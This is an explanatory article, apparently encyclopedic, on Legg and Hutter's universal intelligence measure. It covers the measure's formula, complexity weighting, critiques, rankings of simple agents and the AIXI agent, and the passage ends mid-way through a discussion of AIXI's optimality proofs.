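# Universal intelligence: defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across many environments

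## What a definition of machine intelligence has to settle

Universal intelligence is a numerical measure of intelligence that applies, in principle, to anything that can take in information and act on it, such as a person, a dog, a chess program, or a robot. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter developed it between 2005 and 2007, starting at IDSIA, a Swiss research institute for artificial intelligence. A system's score is the reward it can expect to collect across every environment that a computer program could describe, with simple environments counting for more than complicated ones. Nobody can compute the score exactly, but researchers have based practical tests on the measure, debated its flaws, and used it to define "superintelligent" machines. It also bears on the debate over whether such machines would be dangerous, because it makes success in pursuing goals part of what "intelligence" means.

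Legg and Hutter (2007) begin *Universal Intelligence*, the article that sets out the measure in full, with the complaint that nobody really knows what intelligence is. Rough agreement is enough for most purposes when discussing people, but it fails for machines, which may have senses, bodies and surroundings quite unlike a person's.

### IQ scores and the Turing test

The French psychologist Alfred Binet created the first modern intelligence test in 1905. It had thirty short tasks, such as counting coins and comparing weights, and Binet compared each child's result with those of other children of the same age. William Stern later turned the comparison into a quotient by dividing the age level at which a child performed by the child's real age. Multiplied by 100, this gave an IQ of 120 for a ten-year-old who did as well as a normal twelve-year-old. Modern tests instead fit raw scores to a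 bell curve with a mean of 100 and, in the United States, usually a standard deviation of 15. An IQ of 130 is therefore meaningful only relative to a particular group, whose average it exceeds by two standard deviations.

Scoring individuals against a group works rather well for people. Legg and Hutter accept that IQ scores are stable and that they predict school results. Machines are harder to score this way because one program may outdo another by several orders of magnitude, and the spread shifts whenever the technology improves. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, adds that a machine's rise from 50 to 55 might be a large advance even though it looks small on the human scale. Test makers could norm a separate test on machines, but Chen points out that "IQ" would then have two meanings. It could also no longer be used to compare a machine with a person.

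A second difficulty is that IQ questions are only proxies for broader ability. They work for humans because a person who is good at them tends to be good at much else. A machine could consist only of routines for answering IQ questions, earn a respectable score, and be next to useless at anything else. Large language models make this worry more pressing because their training text contains many similar tests. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) concludes that the tests have no validity for machines. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) makes the weaker claim that a test's validity can fail outside the human population on which psychologists calibrated it. The weaker claim seems right. A high score may well accompany real ability, but the score alone cannot establish it.

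The Turing test uses no norms. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which a judge converses by text with a person and a machine; if the judge cannot tell which is which, the machine counts as intelligent. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, repeat a common objection, that this tests for humanness rather than intelligence. A machine is more likely to pass if it hides how fast it does arithmetic and makes some typing errors. The result also depends on the judge. One judge mistook a human for a machine, reasoning that no human would know so much about Shakespeare.

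In 2007 it was also possible to object that machines were a long way from passing the Turing test, but that is no longer true. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), the best-performing version of GPT-4 passed in 49.7% of 855 games. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) reports a pass in a randomised, controlled trial of the harder three-party game. The other objections still apply. In the 2023 experiment ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot, outperformed GPT-3.5, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the test ranks systems by intelligence. The test also gives only a pass or a fail, and Legg and Hutter observe in *A Formal Definition of Intelligence for Artificial Systems* that it is useful only for agents near the human level. It cannot distinguish a fly from a dog, since both fail, or measure further improvement in a machine that already passes.

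### From seventy definitions to one sentence

To replace these yardsticks, Legg and Hutter turned to existing definitions of intelligence. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists 71 informal definitions, including their own. Of these, 18 come from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. The definitions differ a good deal. The psychologist Herbert Woodrow defines intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity", which favours a child who learns quickly over a knowledgeable adult. Lewis Terman defines it as "the ability to carry on abstract thinking". The AI researcher Marvin Minsky calls it "the ability to solve hard problems", without mentioning learning, and the psychologist Edwin Boring says it is what intelligence tests measure.

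Legg and Hutter find three features that recur across definitions of intelligence. Intelligence is a property of an individual agent interacting with an environment. It is related to the agent's ability to succeed at some objective, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different objectives and environments. They combine these features into their own definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

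The 71 definitions support that sentence less evenly than the word "survey" suggests. In their long 2007 article, Legg and Hutter lead with ten definitions that they chose because they take a similar view, and in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006) they work from six. The part about goals has the least support among psychologists. The word "goal" occurs in nine of the eighteen definitions from AI researchers (including Legg and Hutter's own), in two of the thirty-five from psychologists, and in none of the eighteen collective ones. Psychologists write mostly of learning, adapting and profiting from experience. Legg and Hutter bridge the gap by arguing that success or profit implies some kind of objective. That is a fair reading of "profit", but it is still an interpretation, and it brings the definition closer to what engineers want from a machine than to what most of the psychologists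 wrote. Legg and Hutter are fairly open about this in the 2006 paper, where they expect some researchers to object and reply that a flexible capacity to succeed is what they hope to build anyway.

The definition deliberately omits any list of faculties such as reasoning, planning or language, because Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of whatever capacities an agent has. It also leaves out efficiency, although several AI researchers include limits on time or computing power in their definitions (Pei Wang's requires adaptation "with insufficient knowledge and resources"). Legg and Hutter answer that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. This is an argument against ranking agents by efficiency alone, but it is weaker against counting efficiency as one factor among others.

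Legg and Hutter hold that understanding and consciousness matter only so far as they affect performance. The philosopher Ned Block had imagined a machine that converses without thinking, by looking up every reply in an impossibly large table. Legg and Hutter accept that such a machine would be highly intelligent if it succeeded in enough environments. They also grant that something could be intelligent "in an abstract sense" without having any objective, but they set this possibility aside because such intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence.

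Defining intelligence is a separate matter from testing for it. Legg and Hutter explain the difference with randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence of digits random when it has no significant regularity. Nobody can check for every possible regularity, so people run a set of statistical tests instead. If passing those tests were the definition, someone could construct a sequence with a regular pattern that the tests miss, and it would count as random. Legg and Hutter argue that it is better to keep the strict definition and improve the tests. Some proposals fall between a definition and a test, such as the C-test, a set of sequence puzzles graded by a formal measure of complexity.

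Chen judges definitions by four criteria borrowed from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who thought a scientific definition should be close to the ordinary concept, exact, fruitful and simple. Carnap also thought we should ask which definition is more satisfactory, since none is simply true. Chen counts testability towards fruitfulness, so a score that nobody can compute is at a disadvantage, however exact its formula.

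### Agents, environments and rewards

To state their definition mathematically, Legg and Hutter need precise versions of "agent", "goal" and "environment", which they introduce with a gambling game called the Two Coins Game. In each round, two 50-cent coins are tossed, and before they settle, the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 of them will show heads. The player keeps both coins if the guess is right and gets nothing otherwise.

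The player is the agent, and the environment is whatever tosses the coins and pays out. Each guess is an action, after which the environment returns an observation (how the coins fell) and a reward (one dollar or zero). The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, which gives the probability of guessing 0, 1 or 2 after any history of play. "Always guess 1" is a policy, and so is "keep a tally, and guess whichever total has come up most often". Legg and Hutter identify an agent with its policy and write π for it. They write μ for the environment, which is likewise a rule giving the probability of each observation and reward.

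With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, and no heads and two heads each come up a quarter of the time, so "always guess 1" wins 50 cents a round on average and no policy does better. If each coin instead lands heads 80% of the time, two heads come up in 64% of rounds and one head in 32%, so "always guess 1" earns half as much as "always guess 2". The player with the tally plays poorly at first in both games but ends up playing both well, and the definition is meant to measure this kind of flexibility.

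Legg and Hutter use rewards to give the agent a goal because telling it what to do would presuppose language. An experimenter cannot explain a task to a rat and so rewards it with food for the right behaviour. Legg and Hutter do the same with machines, using the standard framework of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. In a narrow sense the agent's goal is always to get reward, but the environment determines what earns reward, so in a broader sense it sets the goal. An agent with aims of its own gets credit only when pursuing them also earns the environment's reward.

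The value of an agent in an environment is the total reward it can expect to collect there. This total requires a choice of how long to count rewards, and that choice can change which agent is better. For example, one agent might quickly find a way to earn 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the first has about 90 and the second has 36. The second catches up at round 640 and is ahead from then on.

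The usual remedy is to discount later rewards by a fixed factor per round. With a factor of 0.95, though, an agent has little reason to look more than about 20 rounds ahead, and a different factor only moves the limit. Legg and Hutter prefer to admit only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1. Writing r₁, r₂ and so on for the successive rewards, and E for the average over all the ways the interaction might go, the value is

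V = E(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …) ≤ 1.

The Two Coins Game breaks this rule because it gives rewards forever. It would satisfy the rule if the reward for a right guess shrank each round, say from 1/2 in the first to 1/4 in the second and 1/8 in the third. With fair coins, "always guess 1" then has a value of 1/2 and "always guess 2" a value of 1/4. But half of the total possible reward now depends on the first guess, so the tally-keeper gains very little from learning. It would do better if the rewards shrank more slowly. Each environment now sets its own balance between early and late reward.

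### Complexity in bits

A "wide range of environments" must include infinitely many environments, and a sum over them cannot weight them all equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, which requires a measure of simplicity. They use Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object.

A string of a trillion zeros has very low complexity, despite its length, because a very short program can loop a trillion times and print a 0 each time. Suppose another string of the same length begins 111010110000010 and continues as irregularly as a series of coin tosses. In general, the shortest program for such a string has to contain it more or less digit by digit, which takes about a trillion bits. Most strings are like this, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one string in 500 has a program at least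 ten bits shorter than itself.

Program length depends on the language, so the definition has to name a reference machine, a universal Turing machine (an idealised computer able to run any program) on which to measure it. If U is that machine and l(p) the length of a program p, then

K(x) = the smallest l(p) for which U(p) = x.

Switching to another reference machine lengthens a string's shortest program by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator that lets the new machine imitate the old one. A translator of a few thousand bits is negligible for a string whose shortest program runs to a trillion bits, but not for a very simple object, and simple environments carry the most weight in the measure. Legg and Hutter concede that a new reference machine can change how agents rank, though they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines.

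An environment's complexity, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The formula for universal intelligence multiplies an agent's value in each environment by a weight that halves with each extra bit of complexity, then adds up the results. No program can compute K for every environment, so the score cannot be computed either.

### How the measure came about

The 2007 article starts with psychologists' definitions of intelligence, summarizes them in one sentence, and turns that sentence into an equation. But the equation has an earlier source. Hutter had already described AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer could run, and an ordering of agents by intelligence that puts AIXI first. Legg and Hutter explain that their measure is derived from that ordering.

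The definition first appeared in *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (Legg and Hutter, 2005), a two-page conference paper, where it still read "general ability to achieve goals". The popular press covered it within months. In *Measuring the intelligence of a machine*, Fievet (2005) quotes Legg as saying that human intelligence is one specific case of the wider concept he and Hutter were seeking. In an eight-page version from 2006, Legg and Hutter call the measure a variant of Hutter's "Intelligence Order Relation". They submitted the full article to a journal that September, and it came out online on 10 November 2007.

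None of this counts against the measure, but it affects what the survey of definitions can prove. The survey gives reasons for calling a certain quantity "intelligence", but Hutter already had what he needed to define that quantity before the survey. AIXI's top ranking isn't independent evidence that the measure picks out the right thing either, because Hutter constructed the ordering to reflect the equations for AIXI.

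## Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence formula

Legg and Hutter combine an agent's value and the complexity of its environments in one line:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum has one term for every environment μ in the set E, which contains every environment that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the value of agent π in that environment, which is also never more than 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity in bits, so the weight 2^(−K(μ)) is 1/4 for an environment of 2 bits, 1/8 for one of 3 bits and about 1/1000 for one of 10 bits. The result, Υ (the Greek letter upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

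Most of the formula translates the one-sentence definition. V stands for the "ability to achieve", E is the "wide range of environments", and each environment sets the goal by determining what earns reward. The weight needs a separate argument, because nothing in the definition implies that simple environments should count for more than complicated ones.

Although E is infinite, the sum is finite because the reference machine does not allow one complete program to be the beginning of another. If 01 is a program, no other program can begin with 01, so its share is the quarter of all infinite bit strings that begin with 01. The shares of different programs do not overlap, so they cannot add up to more than the whole. The weights therefore add up to at most 1, and no agent can score more than that. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) points out that no agent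 can score exactly 0 or 1 either, because some environments give full reward whatever the agent does and others never give any.

In their 2006 version, Legg and Hutter show that the score, Υ, also equals the agent's expected reward in a single environment that mixes all the others. This environment selects one of the others at random, with probability equal to its weight, and the agent must act without knowing which. (The weights may total less than 1, in which case sometimes no environment is selected and the agent gets no reward.) *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the score as average performance across all computable tasks, which is accurate as long as "average" means an average with these very unequal weights.

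### A case with three environments

Suppose only three environments existed, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits. A specialist has mastered the 5-bit environment but fails almost completely in the other two, while a generalist does fairly well in the two simpler environments and badly in the 5-bit one.

| Complexity | Weight | Specialist's value | Weighted | Generalist's value | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
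| 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.6 | 0.150 |
| 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.0125 | 0.5 | 0.0625 |
| 5 bits | 1/32 | 1.0 | 0.03125 | 0.1 | 0.003125 |
| Total | | 1.2 | about 0.069 | 1.2 | about 0.216 |

Without weights, the two agents tie at 1.2. With them, the generalist scores about three times as high as the specialist. The specialist's perfect score in the 5-bit environment adds only 0.031 to its total, and another agent could gain as much by scoring 0.125 in the 2-bit environment.

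An agent's score depends on the weight of the environments in which it succeeds, not just their number. An agent that scored 0.6 in the 2-bit environment and zero elsewhere would total 0.15, more than twice the specialist's score, despite being narrower. If the first and third environments exchanged complexities, the specialist would beat the generalist by 0.266 to 0.106. Breadth raises an agent's score in the full measure because the weight is spread over many environments, but the spread is uneven, so success counts most in the environments with the most weight.

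*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) counts this as a bias. It argues that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on the few at or below 100. The first claim is true because only finitely many programs are that short. The second is less certain. A single environment of 101 bits has almost no weight, but there may be an enormous number of them, and their combined weight depends on the reference machine. On a machine with no programs shorter than 101 bits, the second claim would be false. The complaint does hold for individual tasks, since mastering any one complicated task, however impressive, barely changes the score.

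### Which environments count

Legg and Hutter want E to be as large as possible, but it can't include every conceivable rule for producing observations and rewards. There are uncountably many such rules, far more than there are programs to describe them, so most have no finite description. Nobody could run one of these on a computer to test an agent, and an agent would find little structure in it to learn. It would also have no weight, because the weight depends on K, the length of a program that describes the rule, and no such program exists.

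Admitting only computable environments is less restrictive than it sounds, because they can be arbitrarily complex and can involve chance. Only the rule governing the chance events has to be computable. A program can easily state the rule that a coin comes up heads half the time, even though no program can generate a typical infinite series of tosses. Legg and Hutter argue that standard physics contains no incomputable laws. Chaotic and quantum systems can be extremely hard to simulate, but they are still computable, and a quantum computer can compute nothing that an ordinary one couldn't compute given enough time. This argument depends on present-day physics, but if physicists did discover an incomputable process, programs would still approximate the world very closely over a huge range of situations, which seems good enough for a measure of this kind.

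The second condition, the cap on total reward, replaces discounting. Discounting limits how far ahead an agent has reason to look, and any such limit is too short for some tasks. Looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. Each choice of discount factor would also give a different measure, and Legg and Hutter wanted a single definition. They considered weighting the reward in round i by 1/i², which makes an agent look further ahead as it gets older. They remark that people of age k don't usually plan more than about k years ahead. They chose the cap because it is simpler and allows discounting to be built into each environment's rewards. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) still follows this convention.

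One objection is that a game designer can limit a game's payout, but the universe may have no such limit. Legg and Hutter answer that the universe doesn't give out rewards. Reward is an interpretation of what happens, as pain is when someone touches a hot stove. That suggests reward belongs inside the agent, but an agent in full control of its own reward could set it to the maximum, much as a person might take drugs. They concede that a more accurate model would consist of an agent, an environment, and a goal system that monitors the environment and issues rewards. For simplicity, they treat the goal system as part of the environment.

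Each environment in E consists of a world and a goal, and its complexity covers both. The same world with a different goal is therefore a different environment, and a goal that takes a long program to specify usually gets less weight than one that takes a short program.

The cap also brings in a second weight alongside complexity, because the total reward available in an environment may be far less than 1. If the most an agent can get is 0.01, even a perfect agent gets only a hundredth of the environment's weight. The sum treats a reward of 0.01 as the same amount of success everywhere, whatever the agent did to get it. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) makes the more general point that the weighted sum assumes different environments can be meaningfully compared and combined into a single measure.

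The cap on total reward has proved awkward in practice. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) call it elegant in theory but note that there is no way to know whether a given program will stay within it. Their test instead uses trials of a fixed length and limits each reward. Leike and Hutter return to an explicit discount. Both approaches require choosing how long to count rewards, which the cap was supposed to make unnecessary.

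### Why complexity sets the weight

Because E is infinite, its environments cannot all have equal weights. The No Free Lunch theorem assumes equal weights, so it does not apply directly. Some preference for simplicity is unavoidable, since only finitely many environments fall below any given complexity and the weights must shrink as complexity rises to keep the total finite. The choices that need defending are to halve the weight for each added bit of complexity and to let complexity alone determine the weight.

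Legg and Hutter appeal to Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Their example is a question from an intelligence test: what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8? Most people answer 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and then gives 58. Both rules fit the data, and the test marks 10 as correct because its rule is simpler. An agent in an unknown environment likewise has many hypotheses that fit everything it has seen. Legg and Hutter conclude that a measure of intelligence should reward agents, on average, for favoring the simpler ones. Halving the weight for each extra bit of program length is a natural way to do this, since each bit has two possible states.

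Universal intelligence measures average performance across environments because an intelligent choice can fail in any one of them. Legg and Hutter imagine someone laying twenty $10 notes on a table and asking "Yes or No?" about each. The player keeps the note after a "Yes" and loses it after a "No". By the thirteenth note any intelligent player will be saying "Yes" every time, but a thirteenth "Yes" gets the player shot. A player too dim to notice the pattern might say "No" and survive. "Yes" is still the intelligent choice because it is the most likely to succeed given the evidence. A score based on this game alone could therefore reward luck over good judgement. In a sum over all environments, the games in which a steady pattern continues should outweigh the rarer and more complicated ones in which it ends in a trap.

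Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty, although many psychologists think of intelligence as the ability to deal with hard problems. To show that a complex environment can be easy, they describe an extremely complex one, with intricate relationships between actions and observations, that always gives the maximum reward. An agent could hardly predict what it will see next, yet doing nothing is a perfect strategy. They consider a problem difficult when its simplest good solution is complex, and this one has a trivial solution. They still weight the environment by its full complexity, because Occam's razor applies to the agent's hypotheses about the environment, which must describe all of it, including the parts that don't affect reward.

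That argument shows which weighting fits Occam's razor, but not that the weighting makes the measure informative. An environment that always gives the maximum reward adds the same amount to every agent's score, so it cannot affect their ranking, and the simplest environments of this kind carry a good deal of weight. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) describes the use of this distribution "instead of an actual measure of difficulty" as a recurrent problem in turning the formula into a test. This criticism is strong for a test, where each trial takes time.

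In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) criticize the appeal to Occam's razor. They welcome relating intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments, but know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be real. They say that "simplicity" is vague and that science finds the simple and the complex side by side, as when elementary particles combine into planets and galaxies. They accept simplicity as a consideration when choosing algorithms, where it can reduce the computation needed and help a prediction carry over to new data, but neither benefit requires the true environment to be simple.

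The formula can be defended against this objection, but the defense limits what a high score shows. The weights set how much each environment counts in a test, and a tester may choose whatever weights seem best. Agents that assume simplicity will do well because simple environments get most of the weight. A high score then shows that an agent would do well in the real world only to the extent that the real world resembles the test, and Occam's razor cannot be used to establish that resemblance if the resemblance itself is in doubt.

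### How simple agents rank

To see whether the formula matches intuition, Legg and Hutter compare a series of agents. They cannot calculate the scores, so they reason from the formula's structure, often using phrases such as "in general" and "it is immediately clear".

Legg and Hutter start with an agent that acts at random. It does well in environments that give high rewards whatever the agent does, but it cannot exploit even the simplest regularity, so they expect its score to be low. They rank it last among agents that aren't actively trying to fail. Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, have since proved something similar for a modified measure. They allow rewards between −1 and 1, and pair each environment with a mirror image in which every reward has the opposite sign. They then construct a reference machine on which the two environments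 always have the same complexity. An agent that ignores its rewards behaves identically in both, so its rewards cancel and it scores exactly 0.

Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, has a very high value when the environment is chess, but chess is too complex to receive much weight, and the machine is useless in every other environment. Legg and Hutter conclude that its score is very low, like the specialist's in the three-environment case. They do not say whether it beats the random agent. In Alexander and Hutter's version it would not, because both score 0. A program that chooses its moves from the board alone ignores its rewards, and a game that rewards losing at chess counts for just as much as chess does, so the program's score is 0.

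The third agent learns in a basic way. It keeps a table of the average reward that followed each pair of observation and action. Nine times out of ten it takes the action with the highest average reward for the current observation, and otherwise it acts at random. Legg and Hutter say it outperforms the random agent in almost all environments and therefore has a higher score. They also rank it above Deep Blue, which misses even trivial patterns.

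The conclusion is plausible but does not follow, because one agent could do better in almost all environments while the other did better in a few simple, heavily weighted ones. Legg and Hutter's next example is a simple environment in which the table learner can do worse than chance. In this alternating environment, the agent receives no observations and chooses between two actions, up and down. In round k it receives a reward of 2^(−k) if its latest action differed from the one before, and nothing otherwise. The best policy is to alternate forever, which gives a total reward of 1/4, since the first reward can come only in the third round.

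The table learner cannot represent "do the opposite of last time", because its table doesn't record its previous action. Once "down" has earned a reward, it keeps choosing "down", and repeating an action earns nothing. If all its estimates start at zero and it breaks ties randomly, its expected reward is about 0.09, compared with 0.125 for the random agent, which alternates half the time by chance. The table learner may still score higher overall, but a proof would have to add up all such losses and show that the gains outweigh them.

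Legg and Hutter's fourth agent has a longer memory, basing its averages on the last two actions, observations and rewards. They consider it immediately clear that this agent will learn to alternate. Taken literally, their description doesn't work, because each positive reward in the alternating environment is smaller than the last. Once the agent has received one, the exact combination of recent rewards never recurs, so its table has no record to consult. The example works if the table leaves rewards out. Such an agent can expect about 0.14 on the same assumptions as before, which is better than either of the others but still far from 1/4, because much of the reward has gone by the time it learns to alternate.

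Legg and Hutter then argue that the longer memory is better in general, since this agent can adapt to any regularity the simpler one can. This may be true in the long run, but a bigger table takes longer to fill. Where the small table would have been enough, the agent with the big one may still be experimenting while the simpler agent is already collecting reward. Because the total reward is capped, this delay can substantially lower the slower agent's score.

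The final step is planning. In the slide environment, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest or climb. Resting in round k gives a reward of 2^(−k−4). Climbing gives no reward, but in the next round the agent slides back down whatever action it takes, and sliding in round k gives 2^(−k). Over two rounds, climbing and then sliding gives more than five times as much reward as resting. According to Legg and Hutter, the two table-based agents mostly stay at the bottom and climb only when they act at random, because each considers only the next reward and resting always gives some. A fifth agent chooses the action with the highest estimated total over the next two rewards, so it finds that climbing is better. Legg and Hutter again infer that this agent does better in general and so has a higher score.

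Each of the two environments has a provably best policy, which requires memory in one and foresight in the other. Extending this from two cases to the whole of E relies on an argument from plausibility. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that theoretical comparisons are usually difficult for more complex agents, and they do not know where to place humans, whose brains are specialised for information from human senses. People might not score much higher than some learning algorithms. Legg and Veness later wrote that "it can be shown" that the measure orders simple adaptive agents sensibly, which is more than the 2007 comparisons show. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* expresses doubt that anyone will prove interesting structural facts about the measure, because such a result would have to depend on the particular choices in the definition or be so general as to be weak. Alexander and Hutter's result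 is a partial exception, though they had to choose the reference machine to suit it. The top of the scale is clearer, because AIXI has the highest possible score by construction.

### Look-up tables and the Chinese room

All these comparisons depend only on how the agent acts, so two agents that act alike get the same score whatever goes on inside them. Some philosophers think this leaves out what makes a system intelligent.

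Ned Block challenged the Turing test by imagining a machine that looks up all its replies in a table. The machine could pass the test, yet it doesn't seem to think. Nobody could build one, but it is finite and logically possible. Legg and Hutter admit that the same challenge applies to their measure, as it does to any test based on external behaviour. They answer that they "simply do not care" whether an agent earns a very high Υ with a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table.

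The example is harder to dismiss as a curiosity because Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that, for any agent, there is a computable agent whose score is as close to it as one likes. Their proof uses a look-up table that copies what the first agent would do in the first k rounds, for every possible history, and then repeats a fixed action forever. Their version of the measure discounts later rewards, so if k is large enough, later rounds hardly affect the score. The original version gives nearly the same result, because the reward that the copied agent has yet to collect after round k shrinks towards zero as k grows, so a large enough table loses almost none of that agent's score. Some table therefore scores almost as well as AIXI, but it would be enormous. If the agent could receive any of ten different signals in each round, a table for just 100 rounds would need about 10^100 entries, far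 more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Legg and Hutter's reply to Block is consistent, and it may be all that an engineer who wants a working machine needs. But they arrived at their definition partly through psychologists who described intelligence as learning from experience, and a table of this kind doesn't learn. Its entries never change. For every possible history, it already contains the action that a learner would have taken at that point. By counting the table as highly intelligent, Legg and Hutter accept that the formula captures learning only through its effects. Someone who thinks that intelligence is partly a matter of how an agent arrives at its actions will find that the formula measures something else, and the reply isn't meant to persuade them otherwise.

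The reply also defends the definition better than it defends any practical test. Υ covers every environment in E, so it leaves out none in which a table could fail. A practical test covers only a sample, and a table compiled for that sample could get full marks and be useless elsewhere. A tester therefore has reason to care where an agent's answers come from, or at least to keep the questions unpredictable. Legg and Hutter recognise a version of this problem when they warn that an agent might cheat by learning the order in which a tester goes through the environments.

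In John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, from 1980, a person who knows no Chinese follows a rule book that specifies which Chinese characters to send out in response to those that come in. To people outside, the room appears to understand Chinese, although the person inside understands none of it. Legg and Hutter reply that if performance is the same with or without understanding, the difference is "of no practical concern", and that it isn't clear how to define understanding that has no measurable effects. They treat consciousness, creativity, emotion and free will the same way, without denying that these exist.

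This position is also coherent, and it is modest because it leaves open whether a machine understands anything and doesn't make the score depend on the answer. But Legg and Hutter go further. They argue that if understanding improves performance somewhere, then Υ partly measures how much understanding an agent has. That would follow if understanding were the only way to get the improvement, but Leike and Hutter's theorem implies that there is another way. For any score an agent achieves through understanding, some table achieves almost the same score. Unless we say that the table understands too, a high Υ cannot distinguish understanding from the use of a table.

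## AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score

Marcus Hutter described AIXI in 2000, five years before he and Legg published a formula that could score it. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) starts with an easier case, in which the agent has a complete description of its environment. The agent then needs only enough computing power to compare every possible plan and follow the one with the highest expected reward. Unlimited computing power would make chess trivial this way, but not driving, because nobody can write down everything that might happen on a road. Hutter replaces the missing description with a weighted mixture of every computable environment.

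### The decision rule

Each time it acts, AIXI starts with the complexity weights used in the formula for Υ, known as the universal prior. It multiplies each weight by the probability that the corresponding environment would have produced the responses seen so far, given the agent's actions. It then uses the new weights to calculate how much reward would follow each available action on average if it kept choosing as well as possible, and takes the action with the highest result.

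Suppose a 2-bit environment shows a green light half the time and a 3-bit environment always shows green. Their starting weights are 1/4 and 1/8. After two green lights in a row, the 2-bit environment's weight falls to 1/16 and the 3-bit environment's stays at 1/8, so the 3-bit environment now counts for twice as much as the 2-bit one.

In symbols, let aₖ be the agent's action in round k, eₖ the environment's response (an observation and a reward rₖ), and m the last round that counts. AIXI takes the action aₖ that achieves the outermost maximum in

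max Σ max Σ … max Σ (rₖ + … + rₘ) × ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ).

Each "max" covers the agent's possible actions in one round, and the Σ after it covers the possible responses. They alternate because the agent sees each response before it has to choose again. The Greek letter ξ (xi) stands for the mixture:

ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ) = Σ 2^(−l(q)),

where the sum includes every program q that outputs the responses e₁…eₘ when it receives the actions a₁…aₘ, and l(q) is the program's length in bits. The responses before round k have already happened, so a program that would have output anything else drops out of the sum. The updating therefore needs no formula of its own. Strictly speaking, AIXI is a family of agents, with a different member for each reference machine and each choice of m.

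Υ, as Legg and Hutter showed in 2006, is an agent's expected reward in a mixture of this kind:

V(π, ξ) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ) = Υ(π).

This holds because expected reward is an average, so we can average within each environment first and then across environments. AIXI is defined as the agent that maximizes the left-hand side, so it has the highest Υ, provided that the definitions of AIXI and Υ use the same weights and the same period for counting rewards.

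Υ scores a whole policy from the first round, whereas AIXI recalculates in every round. AIXI still gets the highest Υ because the best overall policy must include the best continuation after every history that might occur. If a better continuation existed, swapping it in would raise the total. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, notes that this argument requires future rewards to be discounted consistently over time. AIXI's rule isn't limited to rewards, and *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends it to any continuous utility function.

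### A first move that cannot be undone

An agent with the best average can still do terribly in a particular environment. Hutter shows this with two environments in which the first action leads to heaven or hell, and the correct action in one is wrong in the other. Suppose that the correct action is to go left in a 2-bit environment and to go right in a 3-bit environment. If the agent's first action is correct, it receives a reward of 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8 and so on, for a total of 1. Otherwise it gets nothing, whatever it does later.

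| First move | Value in the 2-bit environment (weight 1/4) | Value in the 3-bit environment (weight 1/8) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Right | 0 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Toss a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1875 |

AIXI goes left. If it is in the 3-bit environment, the first missing reward rules out the 2-bit one, and from then on AIXI correctly predicts that every reward will be zero. An agent that tossed a coin would earn half the reward on average in either environment, but its weighted total would be lower, so the formula ranks it below AIXI, even though AIXI earns nothing in the 3-bit environment.

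No agent does well in both environments, and Hutter reasonably doesn't count the failure against AIXI. But AIXI goes left entirely because of the weights, and it would go right if the two environments' complexities were swapped.

The agent does better if it can find out which environment it is in before committing itself. Suppose there is a third opening move, "look", which identifies the environment but uses up a tenth of the total reward. Looking and then moving correctly earns 0.9 in both environments, for a weighted total of about 0.34, so AIXI looks. It would do so as long as looking used up less than a third of the reward. *From AGI to ASI* describes AIXI as solving the problem of exploration implicitly in this sense. The agent needs no separate bonus for curiosity, because it explores whenever it expects the information to gain it more reward than it loses by exploring.

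### Proofs and their conditions

AIXI's top score follows from the definitions, so we can't infer from it how well the agent would do in any particular world. Hutter wanted to show more, and in 2003 he wrote that he expected AIXI to be "universally optimal", meaning that no other program could solve or learn problems in significantly fewer rounds, but he labelled this a claim rather than a theorem.

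If the true environment is computable, the mixture's predictions converge rapidly to the true probabilities. But Leike points out that an agent learns the value of the policy it follows, not the value of actions it never takes. If AIXI underestimates the value of an action and so avoids it, its experience may never correct the mistake.

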